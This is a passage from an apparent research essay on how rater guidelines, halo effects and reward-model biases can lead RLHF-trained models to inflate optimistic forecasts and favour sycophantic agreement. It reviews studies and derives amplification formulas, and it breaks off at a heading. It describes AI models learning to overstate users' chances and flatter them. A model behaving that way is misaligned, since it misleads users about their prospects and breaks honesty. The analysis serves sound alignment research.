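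In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested more directly whether one impression affects another. They showed crowdworkers some answers that the same model had written to a different question. An answer's relevance has no bearing on whether its statements are true, and the instructions told people to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers correctly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. They did not rate the answers worse on repetition, refusal or formatting. Hosking and colleagues suspected that people formed an early opinion of the answer and let it influence the harder judgements.

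This is the halo effect in reverse, with a bad impression lowering ratings of accuracy. If a good impression also raised them, raters would overrate the accuracy of pleasant answers. The experiment did not test this, and people may be quicker to distrust a bad answer than to trust a pleasant one.

In a comparison reported in the appendix, some crowdworkers checked an answer for errors before giving it an overall score, and others only gave a score. The first group's overall scores followed the errors more closely for almost every type of error. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that people who have just looked for something give it more weight. If so, a guideline that makes raters think about encouragement first would make encouragement count for more in the final choice, and one that begins with a factual check would do the same for accuracy. Part of the effect may have another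 cause, since the first group supplied both the error marks and the overall scores, and the same early impression could have influenced both.

The central finding should also hold for warmth. An answer's manner can affect how people judge its facts, even when they are told to judge each quality separately and look facts up. The size and direction of the effect may differ, though. People associate a confident manner with knowledge, which gives them a reason, though a poor one, to believe a confident answer. Friendliness is weaker evidence of expertise, and some raters may find a gushing reply less credible than a plain one. Confidence can also favour the honest forecast, since "Your chance is about 20%" is more assertive than "I think you could well get this".

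A halo effect from warmth would favour the inflated answer only when that answer is also the warmer of the two. If both answers in a pair are warm, both benefit, and the 70% answer gains nothing over the 20% one. But good news could also produce a halo, since a rater may like the 70% answer for its content and then find reasons to believe it. The inflated answer would then have an advantage even when both answers have the same tone.

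### Ordinary users' impressions of accuracy

Crowdworkers looking for errors are doing an unusual task. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) examines what people reward when they use their own judgement. It reanalyses PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people from many countries talked to 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants scored every answer from 1 to 100 and later rated their favourite on qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety.

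People perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, though the link with factuality was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length went with an increase of 0.09 standard deviations in perceived factuality. The density of names and numbers, which Chen and colleagues used as a rough sign of factual content, had almost no link to perceived factuality (0.01). Length also had the strongest association with the overall score, at 5.56 points per standard deviation, although the survey had no question about whether people cared about length.

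This fits the idea that readers infer accuracy from features that are easy to see, but their inferences may not have been wrong. The survey question combined "factual" with "informative", and longer answers often are more informative. Also, nobody checked the facts in the answers, so the reanalysis cannot show whether the people impressed by length overlooked mistakes.

Other results from the same data count against a strong halo. The reasons people gave for choosing an answer matched their ratings of the quality they named. The association was between 0.20 and 0.58 for the same quality, but averaged 0.00 to 0.07 for the other qualities. Someone who said they chose an answer for its accuracy had usually rated it highly for accuracy, and had not just credited an answer they liked with every good quality. Differences in positive wording and in praise for the user had no reliable association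 with the reasons people gave.

Two things weaken that reassurance. People gave their reasons and ratings together, after the conversation ended, and may have adjusted one to fit the other. And when Chen and colleagues averaged the ratings for each model, models that scored higher on one of the seven qualities tended to score higher on the others, with a mean correlation of 0.92. A halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every rating, could produce that pattern, but so could models that really are better or worse at everything.

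### How people vote without a guideline

A tone rule also adds to whatever preference people already have. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, with no guideline to follow. In April 2025, researchers at LMArena, the site's operator, published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which sorts the answers by tone and compares how often each tone won.

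They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each chatbot's replies into five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive". They instructed it to consider only the chatbot's style and to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was. "Very positive" covered replies that were extremely enthusiastic or highly encouraging, and "neutral" covered calm, factual ones.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, while positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, a 64% win rate corresponds to about half the score gap of a 75% win rate. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of votes, so the preference was not simply for niceness. Arena thinks very negative answers did well because of requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a rude reply.

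These win rates do not account for other differences between the answers, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that included length, formatting and emoji as well as tone. In this model, the advantage of a very positive tone over a neutral one was about two fifths smaller than in a version that left out length and formatting. When the researchers adjusted for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for an expressive manner, fell in the site's rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

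LMArena warned that the analysis is observational and that positive answers might just be better. Its own examples show the problem. The sample "negative" reply is a grumpy answer to a riddle about how many sisters a girl has, and it says seven when the correct number is one. A voter may have rejected it for the error rather than the tone. The sample "very negative" reply correctly tells a user that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge, and calls the question nonsense. It is blunt, but much of its negativity comes from denying what the user assumed. A plain statement that an application will probably fail might get a similar label, in which case the tone categories would partly measure content.

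The LMArena votes indicate only that many people prefer enthusiastic answers without being asked to, so a developer who adds a tone rule reinforces an existing preference. LMArena did not measure whether those answers contained more optimistic claims or whether voters believed them.

### When a caveat sounds discouraging

The third route begins with what an answer leaves out. Consider two forecasts for the grant applicant:

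- "You have a good chance, although the competition is strong."
- "You probably won't get it, although reviewers do vary."

Cutting the second half of the first sentence makes the forecast more optimistic, while cutting the second half of the other makes it more pessimistic. A general dislike of hedges would therefore make both good and bad forecasts more confident. A rule about encouragement instead gives the rater a reason to penalise the warning about competition but keep the remark about reviewers. A model that learned this pattern would hedge bad news and state good news without qualification.

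Hosking and colleagues found that answers written under the cautious prompt had the lowest quality ratings of any style. The prompt also made the model refuse to help more often, in 24% of answers rather than 3.5%. In their earlier experiment, refusal had lowered quality scores more than any other error, so some of the low ratings may reflect unhelpfulness rather than hedging. Even with refusals excluded, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the authors found fewer. Sounding unsure seems to have made those answers less credible to crowdworkers, even when they were more accurate.

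Ordinary users were more tolerant of caution in the PRISM data. Chen and colleagues counted phrases that expressed caution or added a caveat, and found they made almost no difference to an answer's score (0.05 points per standard deviation, well within the margin of error). Phrases in which a model refused or stressed that it was only an AI lowered the score by 2.14 points. People seem to have minded refusals more than warnings. The penalty for refusal was smaller in conversations about controversial subjects, where people may have expected some reserve.

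That near-zero result is the best evidence against this route, at least for people without a guideline, but it averages over every kind of caveat. Users might dislike caveats that spoil good news and welcome ones that soften bad news, and the two effects could cancel out. Chen and colleagues did not sort the phrases that way. Their count would also miss the most useful warning in the grant example, "This funder rejects four applications in five", because it contains no cautious phrase. It confidently states an unwelcome fact, and raters might penalise it as discouraging even if they have no objection to hedges.

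Instructions can also lead raters to favour too much hedging. OpenAI suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because its raters had been rewarding humility. Raters who are told to reward both humility and encouragement must decide for themselves how much doubt is too much, and a rule against preachiness gives them another reason to prefer responses without warnings.

### What training and clear rules can do

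Professional raters might resist this because they have a written guideline, practice in applying it and often a rule that puts truth first. A rater who has learned to score tone and accuracy separately could reward the warm 20% answer for its tone and reject the warm 70% answer for its content, as the developer intended.

Hosking and colleagues thought that precise instructions, plenty of examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of raters would partly solve the problems they found. Their crowdworkers seem to have been paying attention, since they gave the mismatched answers lower ratings more than 97% of the time, but they lacked time and perhaps knowledge. The researchers paid 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for errors, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. In that time a worker had to read the prompt and two answers, look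 up any doubtful facts and mark several kinds of error. A developer that pays for longer checks could expect to catch more errors.

In the driving game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught some players to calculate one of the two standards, gave them examples and let them practise with feedback. With ten people in each group, the training moved choices towards the intended standard in both cases (p < 0.01 for each). The evidence for this effect was stronger than for rewording the question.

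The training worked less reliably when the players moved to a different game, with a spaceship instead of a vehicle and new scoring rules. Players who had learned to add up points still did so, but those who had learned the harder standard of comparing each route with the best possible play did no better than an untrained group. The researchers suspected fatigue, although the untrained players already came fairly close to that standard, which left less room for improvement. Raters face a similar change when they move from a grant application to a medical prognosis. A simple rule such as "never reward a probability you know to be too high" might carry over better than a method for working out the right probability.

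Showing people the relevant figure also helped. In another version of the game, the researchers displayed each route's score under one of the standards without telling players to use it. Compared with 42 players who saw neither score, the groups who saw one (39 and 43 people) shifted their choices significantly towards that standard. A rater who sees the funder's acceptance rate beside the two answers is in a similar position, and has much less reason to accept a friendly tone in place of evidence.

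Trained raters should therefore do well on questions with a published acceptance rate, because they can apply a truth rule by checking answers against that rate. The rule is less useful for the short story whose chances could be called either "good" or "fair", since even a careful rater cannot find the correct probability. A rater who cannot choose between answers on accuracy will choose on something else, and if the guideline asks for encouragement, that is the obvious criterion.

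Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave raters an instruction about tone and then measured how they judged accuracy. The PRISM participants and Chatbot Arena voters had no such instruction either. An experiment that gave raters a tone instruction could also separate the routes by asking for an accuracy score alongside each choice. If raters misread the rule, they would choose the 70% answer more often but still score it as inaccurate. If a halo effect were the cause, the accuracy score would rise too, and reminding raters that truth comes first would help little, because they would believe they were already following that rule.

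## What the reward model learns from these choices

A developer who trains a reward model on raters' labels has no record of why each answer won. If the model scores the warm 70% answer above the warm 20% one, raters may have preferred the inflated forecast. Or they may have cared only about warmth, but the warm answers they saw were usually inflated, so the model learned to score inflated answers higher too.

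The remedy depends on what raters are rewarding. If they prefer inflation, the developer has to change how they choose, for example by showing them the acceptance rate. If they reward only warmth, they are already doing what the developer wanted, so the developer has to change which answers they compare.

### When raters prefer the inflated answer

Suppose warmth adds a fixed amount w to an answer's score, and inflation adds a fixed amount i. The plain 20% answer then scores 0, the warm 20% answer w, the plain 70% answer i, and the warm 70% answer w + i. When raters compare the two warm answers, w cancels out:

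P(warm 70% preferred to warm 20%) = σ((w + i) − w) = σ(i)

If i is 0.5, the inflated answer wins 62% of the time. Conversely, if raters choose the warm 70% answer over the warm 20% one 62% of the time, training will set i to about 0.5, whether the raters misread the guideline or were influenced by a halo effect.

More labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. The usual check on a reward model would not reveal the problem either, because developers often measure accuracy as agreement with labels they held back from training, and a reward model that ignored inflation would agree with fewer of those labels. A single overall score can also easily hide factual mistakes, since Hosking and colleagues found that they lowered crowdworkers' scores much less than some other faults did.

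### When raters reward only warmth

Now suppose the raters are indifferent to the forecast, but every pair in the data sets the warm 70% answer against the plain 20% one. This could happen if the model that wrote the answers tended to overstate the odds whenever it wrote warmly. The raters choose the warm 70% answer 82% of the time. The logistic function reaches 0.82 at about 1.5, so training has to make w + i equal 1.5, but nothing in the data fixes w or i separately. Here are five of the possible splits, with the win rates each one predicts:

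| Warmth adds (w) | Inflation adds (i) | Warm 70% beats plain 20% | Warm 70% beats warm 20% | Plain 70% beats warm 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −0.5 | 82% | 38% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 82% | 68% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The raters in this example have an i of 0, but they would make the same choices if they disliked inflation and loved warmth (i = −0.5), or if they cared only about good news (i = 1.5). Even a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between these possibilities.

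How training divides the weight between warmth and inflation depends on the reward model. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the two features, and both weights start at zero. Warmth and inflation always appear together, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and they end at 0.75 each. This reward model would favour the warm 70% answer over the warm 20% one 68% of the time, although the raters would choose each equally often.

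A real reward model is a large neural network that works from the text, so the split depends partly on which feature is easier to detect. A high forecast is easier to detect than one that is too high, because the second requires comparing the forecast with the acceptance rate. The network might therefore learn to reward all high forecasts, including accurate ones.

Matched pairs can separate the two weights. Suppose the developer adds 100 pairs in which both answers are warm and only the forecast differs, and the raters split evenly. The estimate of i will then be about zero, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way, which rules out every other row of the table. In ordinary data, warmth and inflation would often, but not always, go together. The exceptions would also help separate the weights, but if there are only a few, the estimate will be imprecise.

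Research on learning from comparisons has long studied this problem under the name "causal confusion". Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features and noise in people's stated preferences both made training more likely to learn the wrong reward. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives a simple example in which a person always chooses a large red box over a small blue one because of its size. A reward model that responds only to colour makes no mistakes on this data. The paper proposes collecting people's reasons along with their choices, which reduced the confusion in its experiments. A rater who wrote "I liked the friendly opening" would supply the information that the label leaves out, provided they knew their own reasons.

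*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sets a goal for such repairs: the score should not respond to features that have no effect on an answer's true quality, such as length. A developer who wants encouraging answers needs a slightly different goal, a score that rises with warmth and falls with inflated claims, even when both appear in the same answer.

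### Plain, emphatic and hedged replies

The studies that come closest to testing this vary how much doubt an answer expresses rather than how hopeful it is. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave a public reward model from the Open Assistant project questions about capital cities, with replies that used 30 phrases language models often write, such as "I think it's". In a separate test, 25 people saw only the start of a reply and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

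| Type of reply | Mean reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic ("I'm certain it's...") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") | −1.86 | 10% |

People treated plain and emphatic replies almost alike, but the reward model scored them more than three points apart. Hedged replies came last on both measures. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time.

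Raters had shown no such strong preference. They had penalised hedges but had not favoured emphasis. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and emphatic phrases in the four datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. Within pairs, raters had chosen hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

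The study establishes that the raters and the reward model both disfavoured hedges. It does not show that the reward model magnified a slight dislike into a severe one, because the two measurements are not closely comparable. The test replies were only opening phrases, which were probably rare in the training data, so the size of the scores may mean little. The hedged texts in the datasets may also have been worse in other ways.

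Zhou and colleagues suggested training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty and adding more varied expressions of doubt to the data. They also considered swapping the labels on some pairs, but warned that this could introduce new biases. They did not test any of these changes.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

A cleaner test changes only the confidence attached to an answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each answer.

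The researchers tested the conventional reward model ArmoRM and Tulu 2, a language model trained directly on preference pairs, which can also score answers. When the answers were otherwise identical, both models usually favoured the version with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. When they gave the bad answer in a pair high confidence and the good answer low confidence, both models chose the bad answer much more often than before.

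Leng and colleagues developed two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, so that the answer raters chose appears with high and low confidence, and so does the one they rejected. Training minimises this loss:

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The loss is small when high confidence raises the score of a chosen answer and lowers the score of a rejected one.

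The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores while the policy trains. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. It then uses this formula, where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − average) × (s − 0.5)

An answer that states 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 points if it scores one point below.

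The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with each correction and tested them on six sets of questions. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, ordinary training left Llama 3 with an error of 0.173. PPO-M reduced this to 0.121 and PPO-C to 0.046, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. The corrections helped much less on school maths problems when the model had to answer without showing its working. The model got only about 11% of these right, and its calibration error stayed above 0.80 with either method.

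Both corrections are weak against inflated forecasts because PPO-M treats the rater's choice as a sign of which answer is better, and PPO-C relies on the reward model's score in the same way. If raters have chosen the warm 70% answer, PPO-M will teach the reward model to prefer that answer when it also claims high confidence. These methods can fix a reward model that favours confidence regardless of quality, but they can't fix labels from raters who mistook an overly optimistic forecast for a good one.

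### Hedged correct answers against plain wrong ones

Reward models have improved since 2024, but they are still biased against expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Three were Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was the older Open Assistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used.

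The questions came from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and school maths. For each question, the researchers wrote a correct and a wrong answer, each with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argued that a reward model able to do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec put these outcomes in the same order.

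None of the models kept to that order. When the researchers hedged the correct answer but not the wrong one, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows the drop for each model, before and after a correction.

| Reward model | Drop before correction (points) | Drop after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
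| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The Open Assistant model had the smallest drop, but its accuracy on these questions was close to chance anyway. The top-ranked model, Skywork's Llama 8B, did badly on maths, scoring a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It also scored the plain version of a wrong maths answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time. The one exception to the general pattern was the Allen Institute's model, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong options.

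To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues worked on the list of numbers that a reward model computes for each answer just before it produces a score. They averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the list for every new answer, h:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The correction requires no retraining. It removed nearly all of the average penalty, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The effect also carried over to ordinary answers. In the 257 RewardBench 2 cases where the correction changed the preferred answer, an AI judge rated the new choice as more uncertain than the old one, with an average of 3.29 out of 10 against 2.40.

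A related experiment shows that such a correction can go too far. The researchers attached the words "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer to each question, and noted which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured how well that label correlated with whether the model picked the correct answer without labels. For Skywork's Qwen 8B model, removing the direction for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama 8B model, the same full-strength correction cut it from 0.35 to 0.13. The Llama model's preference for confidence contained useful information about when it was right, and the correction removed some of it.

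When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise get right, the models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The method, which here meant removing a direction for agreement with the user, could not reliably reduce this error without also making the models less likely to side with users who were right.

Inflation is probably more like agreement than hedging in this respect. Some applicants do have strong prospects, so a correction that penalised all hopeful answers would also penalise accurate ones. To target inflation alone, a developer would need a direction that represents how far a forecast exceeds the evidence, and a reward model may have no simple direction for that.

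### From a slight imbalance to a strong preference

Fein and colleagues did not trace the bias against doubt back to the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made that link for other features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature.

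Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges. The reward models were all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs from Skywork. Across the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was above 50% on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% on list formatting, which people also favoured.

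The result for vagueness is the most relevant to forecasts. Reward models preferred answers with many broad claims to answers with a few specific ones far more often than people did. "You have a real chance here" is a broad claim, and it is harder to prove wrong than a specific one like "about 20%". But the questions in this part of the study were about research on language processing, so the finding may not extend to questions about a person's prospects.

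The reward models and the people chose the sycophantic version at similar rates, but they disagreed about 40% of the time because they often chose it in different pairs. The AI judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, a gap of just 0.18 points under the Bradley-Terry model. Jargon in ordinary data may come with expertise or detail, and people liked it less when the rewrites isolated it. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

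One would expect this pattern if the reward models had learned to reward a feature that merely accompanied good answers, as in the grant example where raters reward only warmth. The correlations alone cannot prove that this happened, because a reward model starts out as a language model and may have inherited some preferences from that model.

The repair is better evidence that the data matter. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original label, so the answer with the feature was still the rejected one. After the reward model was trained further on these pairs and some from Chatbot Arena, its average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

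However, disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the extra training made them choose such answers even less often. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns of a different side effect, in which correcting one bias redirects training towards another.

A developer could apply the same method to forecasts by having a model add overstated odds to answers that raters had rejected, so that inflation no longer predicted which answer won. But the developer would need to know which forecasts were already overstated, and could not rely on raters who never checked them.

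### From doubt to good news

None of these studies varied the raters' guideline, so the biases they found can't be attributed to a rule about tone, though such a rule could strengthen them. If a developer asks for encouragement and raters respond by marking down caveats, the new labels will train the reward model to penalise caveats more heavily than it may already do.

A bias against doubt would also not be enough to favour inflation. None of the four grant answers contains a hedge, so a penalty on hedges would not make a reward model score 70% above 20%. The bias matters more when nobody knows the acceptance rate. An honest reply might then be "It's hard to say, but I'd guess your chances are below even", and an inflated one "You have a strong application". The honest reply would lose points for its doubt, whatever the raters thought of its forecast. The same penalty would apply to hedged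 good news, such as "I'm not certain, but this looks promising".

Results for warmth itself are less worrying so far. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write answers to questions about social values in 16 styles, varying warmth and confidence separately. They tested two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges. Without any information about the user, these models tended to prefer confident and wordy answers. The main findings do not include a similar preference for warm ones. When style and values favoured different answers, the models tended to follow style, even when they had information about the user's values.

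More recent reward models still show the same kind of weakness. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, chosen because style favoured the worse answer. The models picked the voters' preferred answer 20% to 51% of the time. These pairs were deliberately hard, so the figures don't describe everyday performance. Liu and colleagues also developed a method that estimates which features, such as length or confidence, most affect the scores in a new dataset, then reduces those features' influence. It raised the average by 18 points.

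A developer could test a tone rule directly by training one reward model on labels from a neutral guideline and another on labels from the same guideline with the added sentence. The test would need matched pairs to show how much of any increase in weight went to inflation. If every pair set the warm 70% answer against the plain 20% one, the added sentence might raise the combined weight on warmth and inflation from 1.5 to 2.0, but the developer could not tell how much of the increase went to each.

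## How training enlarges a small preference

If raters choose the warm 70% answer over the warm 20% one 62% of the time, which is a mild preference, the reward model will score the 70% answer about 0.5 higher. Training then moves the policy towards answers that score well, rather than reproducing the raters' proportions. Depending on how far the developer lets the policy move, the finished model may give the inflated answer nearly every time.

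*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a formula for this effect. The paper is about sycophancy in the narrow sense of agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but its central theorem applies to any measurable feature of an answer, so it also covers inflated forecasts. The grant examples below apply the theorem to a case that the paper does not discuss.

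### Reward against distance from the starting point

In the last step of RLHF, the developer wants high reward from a policy that stays close to the base policy, meaning the model as it was before this step. For each prompt, the ideal policy maximises:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β gives reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the base policy.

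This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised version, training only reweights answers the base policy could already write. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^β.

The theorem follows from this solution. Let g be 1 for an inflated answer and 0 for any other. Then:

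change in the inflated share = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers the base policy would write. It is positive if inflated answers have a higher average weight than the rest. Since Z is always positive, inflation grows exactly when the covariance is positive.

### From 30% to 76%

Suppose the base policy inflates 30% of its answers to the grant question, and each of those earns 0.5 more reward than an accurate answer. At a pressure of 1, an accurate answer has a weight of 1 and an inflated one a weight of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The inflated share becomes:

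(0.3 × 1.65) / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7 × 1) = 41%

At a pressure of 4, the inflated answer's weight is e^2, or about 7.39, and the share becomes 76%. The raters' preference is the same in both cases.

The example assumes that every inflated answer earns one reward and every accurate answer earns another. Real rewards also vary with length, style and everything else a reward model responds to. The result still holds if rewards vary in the same way within each group, but it can fail badly if they don't. A pressure of 4 also doesn't mean much by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

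When the pressure is weak, the formula reduces to a comparison of average rewards:

change in the inflated share ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of inflated answers − mean reward of accurate answers)

Here p is the share the base policy already inflates. At a pressure of 0.1, the increase in the grant example is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about one percentage point.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the unchanged policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues proved a matching result:

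change in the inflated share = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

U is an answer's rank, expressed as the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. Because only the order of the scores matters, an inflated answer's advantage in the grant example could be 0.01 or 0.5 without changing the result. The developer gets an inflated answer whenever at least one of the N answers is inflated, which happens 51% of the time with two answers, 76% with four and 99.7% with sixteen. With realistic variation in the scores, however, an advantage of 0.01 would rarely decide which answer wins.

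### When inflation does not grow

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the base policy almost never inflates, or almost always does. Here is what happens to three starting shares when inflation earns an extra 0.5:

| Share before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 4 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |

When the question states the acceptance rate, a model may well start near the top row, as the models in Cho and Koshiyama's test did. But strong training pressure can make even a rare behaviour common.

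Actual training may amplify rare habits more slowly than the ideal solution suggests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection, gives a formula for a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. In that formula, a behaviour's log-odds (the logarithm of how often it occurs divided by how often it doesn't) grow in proportion to its reward advantage times p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that show the behaviour. For the same advantage, the log-odds of a habit found in 1% of answers start growing about 21 times more slowly than those of a habit found in 30%. In the ideal solution, both would grow at the same rate.

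Reflection fitted the formula's one constant on a single run. A related equation for total reward, using the same constant, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler method, based on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The behaviour formula also predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. None of the behaviours Reflection describes was an inflated forecast. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

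Reflection wanted its model to admit ignorance, but the model did so too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward it. Reflection first had to train the model on examples in which about two thirds of the replies declined to answer. Warm sample answers that overstate the odds could similarly make inflation common enough for later training to amplify.

Inflation can also shrink if most of the highest-scoring answers are accurate. Suppose every inflated answer scores 0.5. Most accurate answers score 0, but one in twenty also gives excellent advice on the proposal and scores 2. Inflated answers still score higher on average (0.5 against 0.1), and at a pressure of 1 their share rises from 30% to 35%. At a pressure of 2 it falls to 24%, and at 4 to 2%, because the excellent answers now make up most of the total. Similarly, a reward model that prefers accuracy on average could still amplify inflation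 if a few glowing, overstated replies got the top scores.

### Tracing the gap back to raters

Optimisation can enlarge a reward gap but does not create one, so Shapira and colleagues look for the gap's source in the raters' choices. Only pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one matter here. For each of these pairs, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average the results. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, that average equals the gap in mean reward. Even if the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error.

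Counting wins can therefore mislead. Suppose raters pick the inflated forecast 62% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs. In the tenth, the inflated forecast is absurd ("You're certain to get it") and they pick it 1% of the time. Inflated answers win 56% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly below zero, so weak training would not increase inflation, though stronger training would. At a pressure of 1, the inflated share rises from 30% to 39%. Because the absurd promises disappear while the plausible ones spread, a developer who checked only for absurd claims would see an improvement.

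Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean towards agreement because an agreeing answer feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this conjecture. An applicant rating a forecast of their own success would have a further reason to favour agreement, because they want the forecast to be true.

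### Measuring the gap in public reward models

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions where the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?". They generated 128 replies to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They scored the replies with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

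The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply. On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher, so more optimisation should make a policy more truthful on those prompts.

A best-of-N test supported this. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. This result is partly built into the test, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the researchers had measured the score gap on replies from a different model, so it did not come only from one model's writing. They also compared a Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning, and found it more sycophantic afterwards.

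The agreeing replies may have differed in tone as well as content, because the model that wrote them was told to support the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect a preference for an "encouraging" style, and they did not control for length or sentiment. The experiment therefore cannot separate a reward for warmth from a reward for false agreement, the distinction that matters most for a rule about tone.

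### A penalty on agreement, and one on inflation

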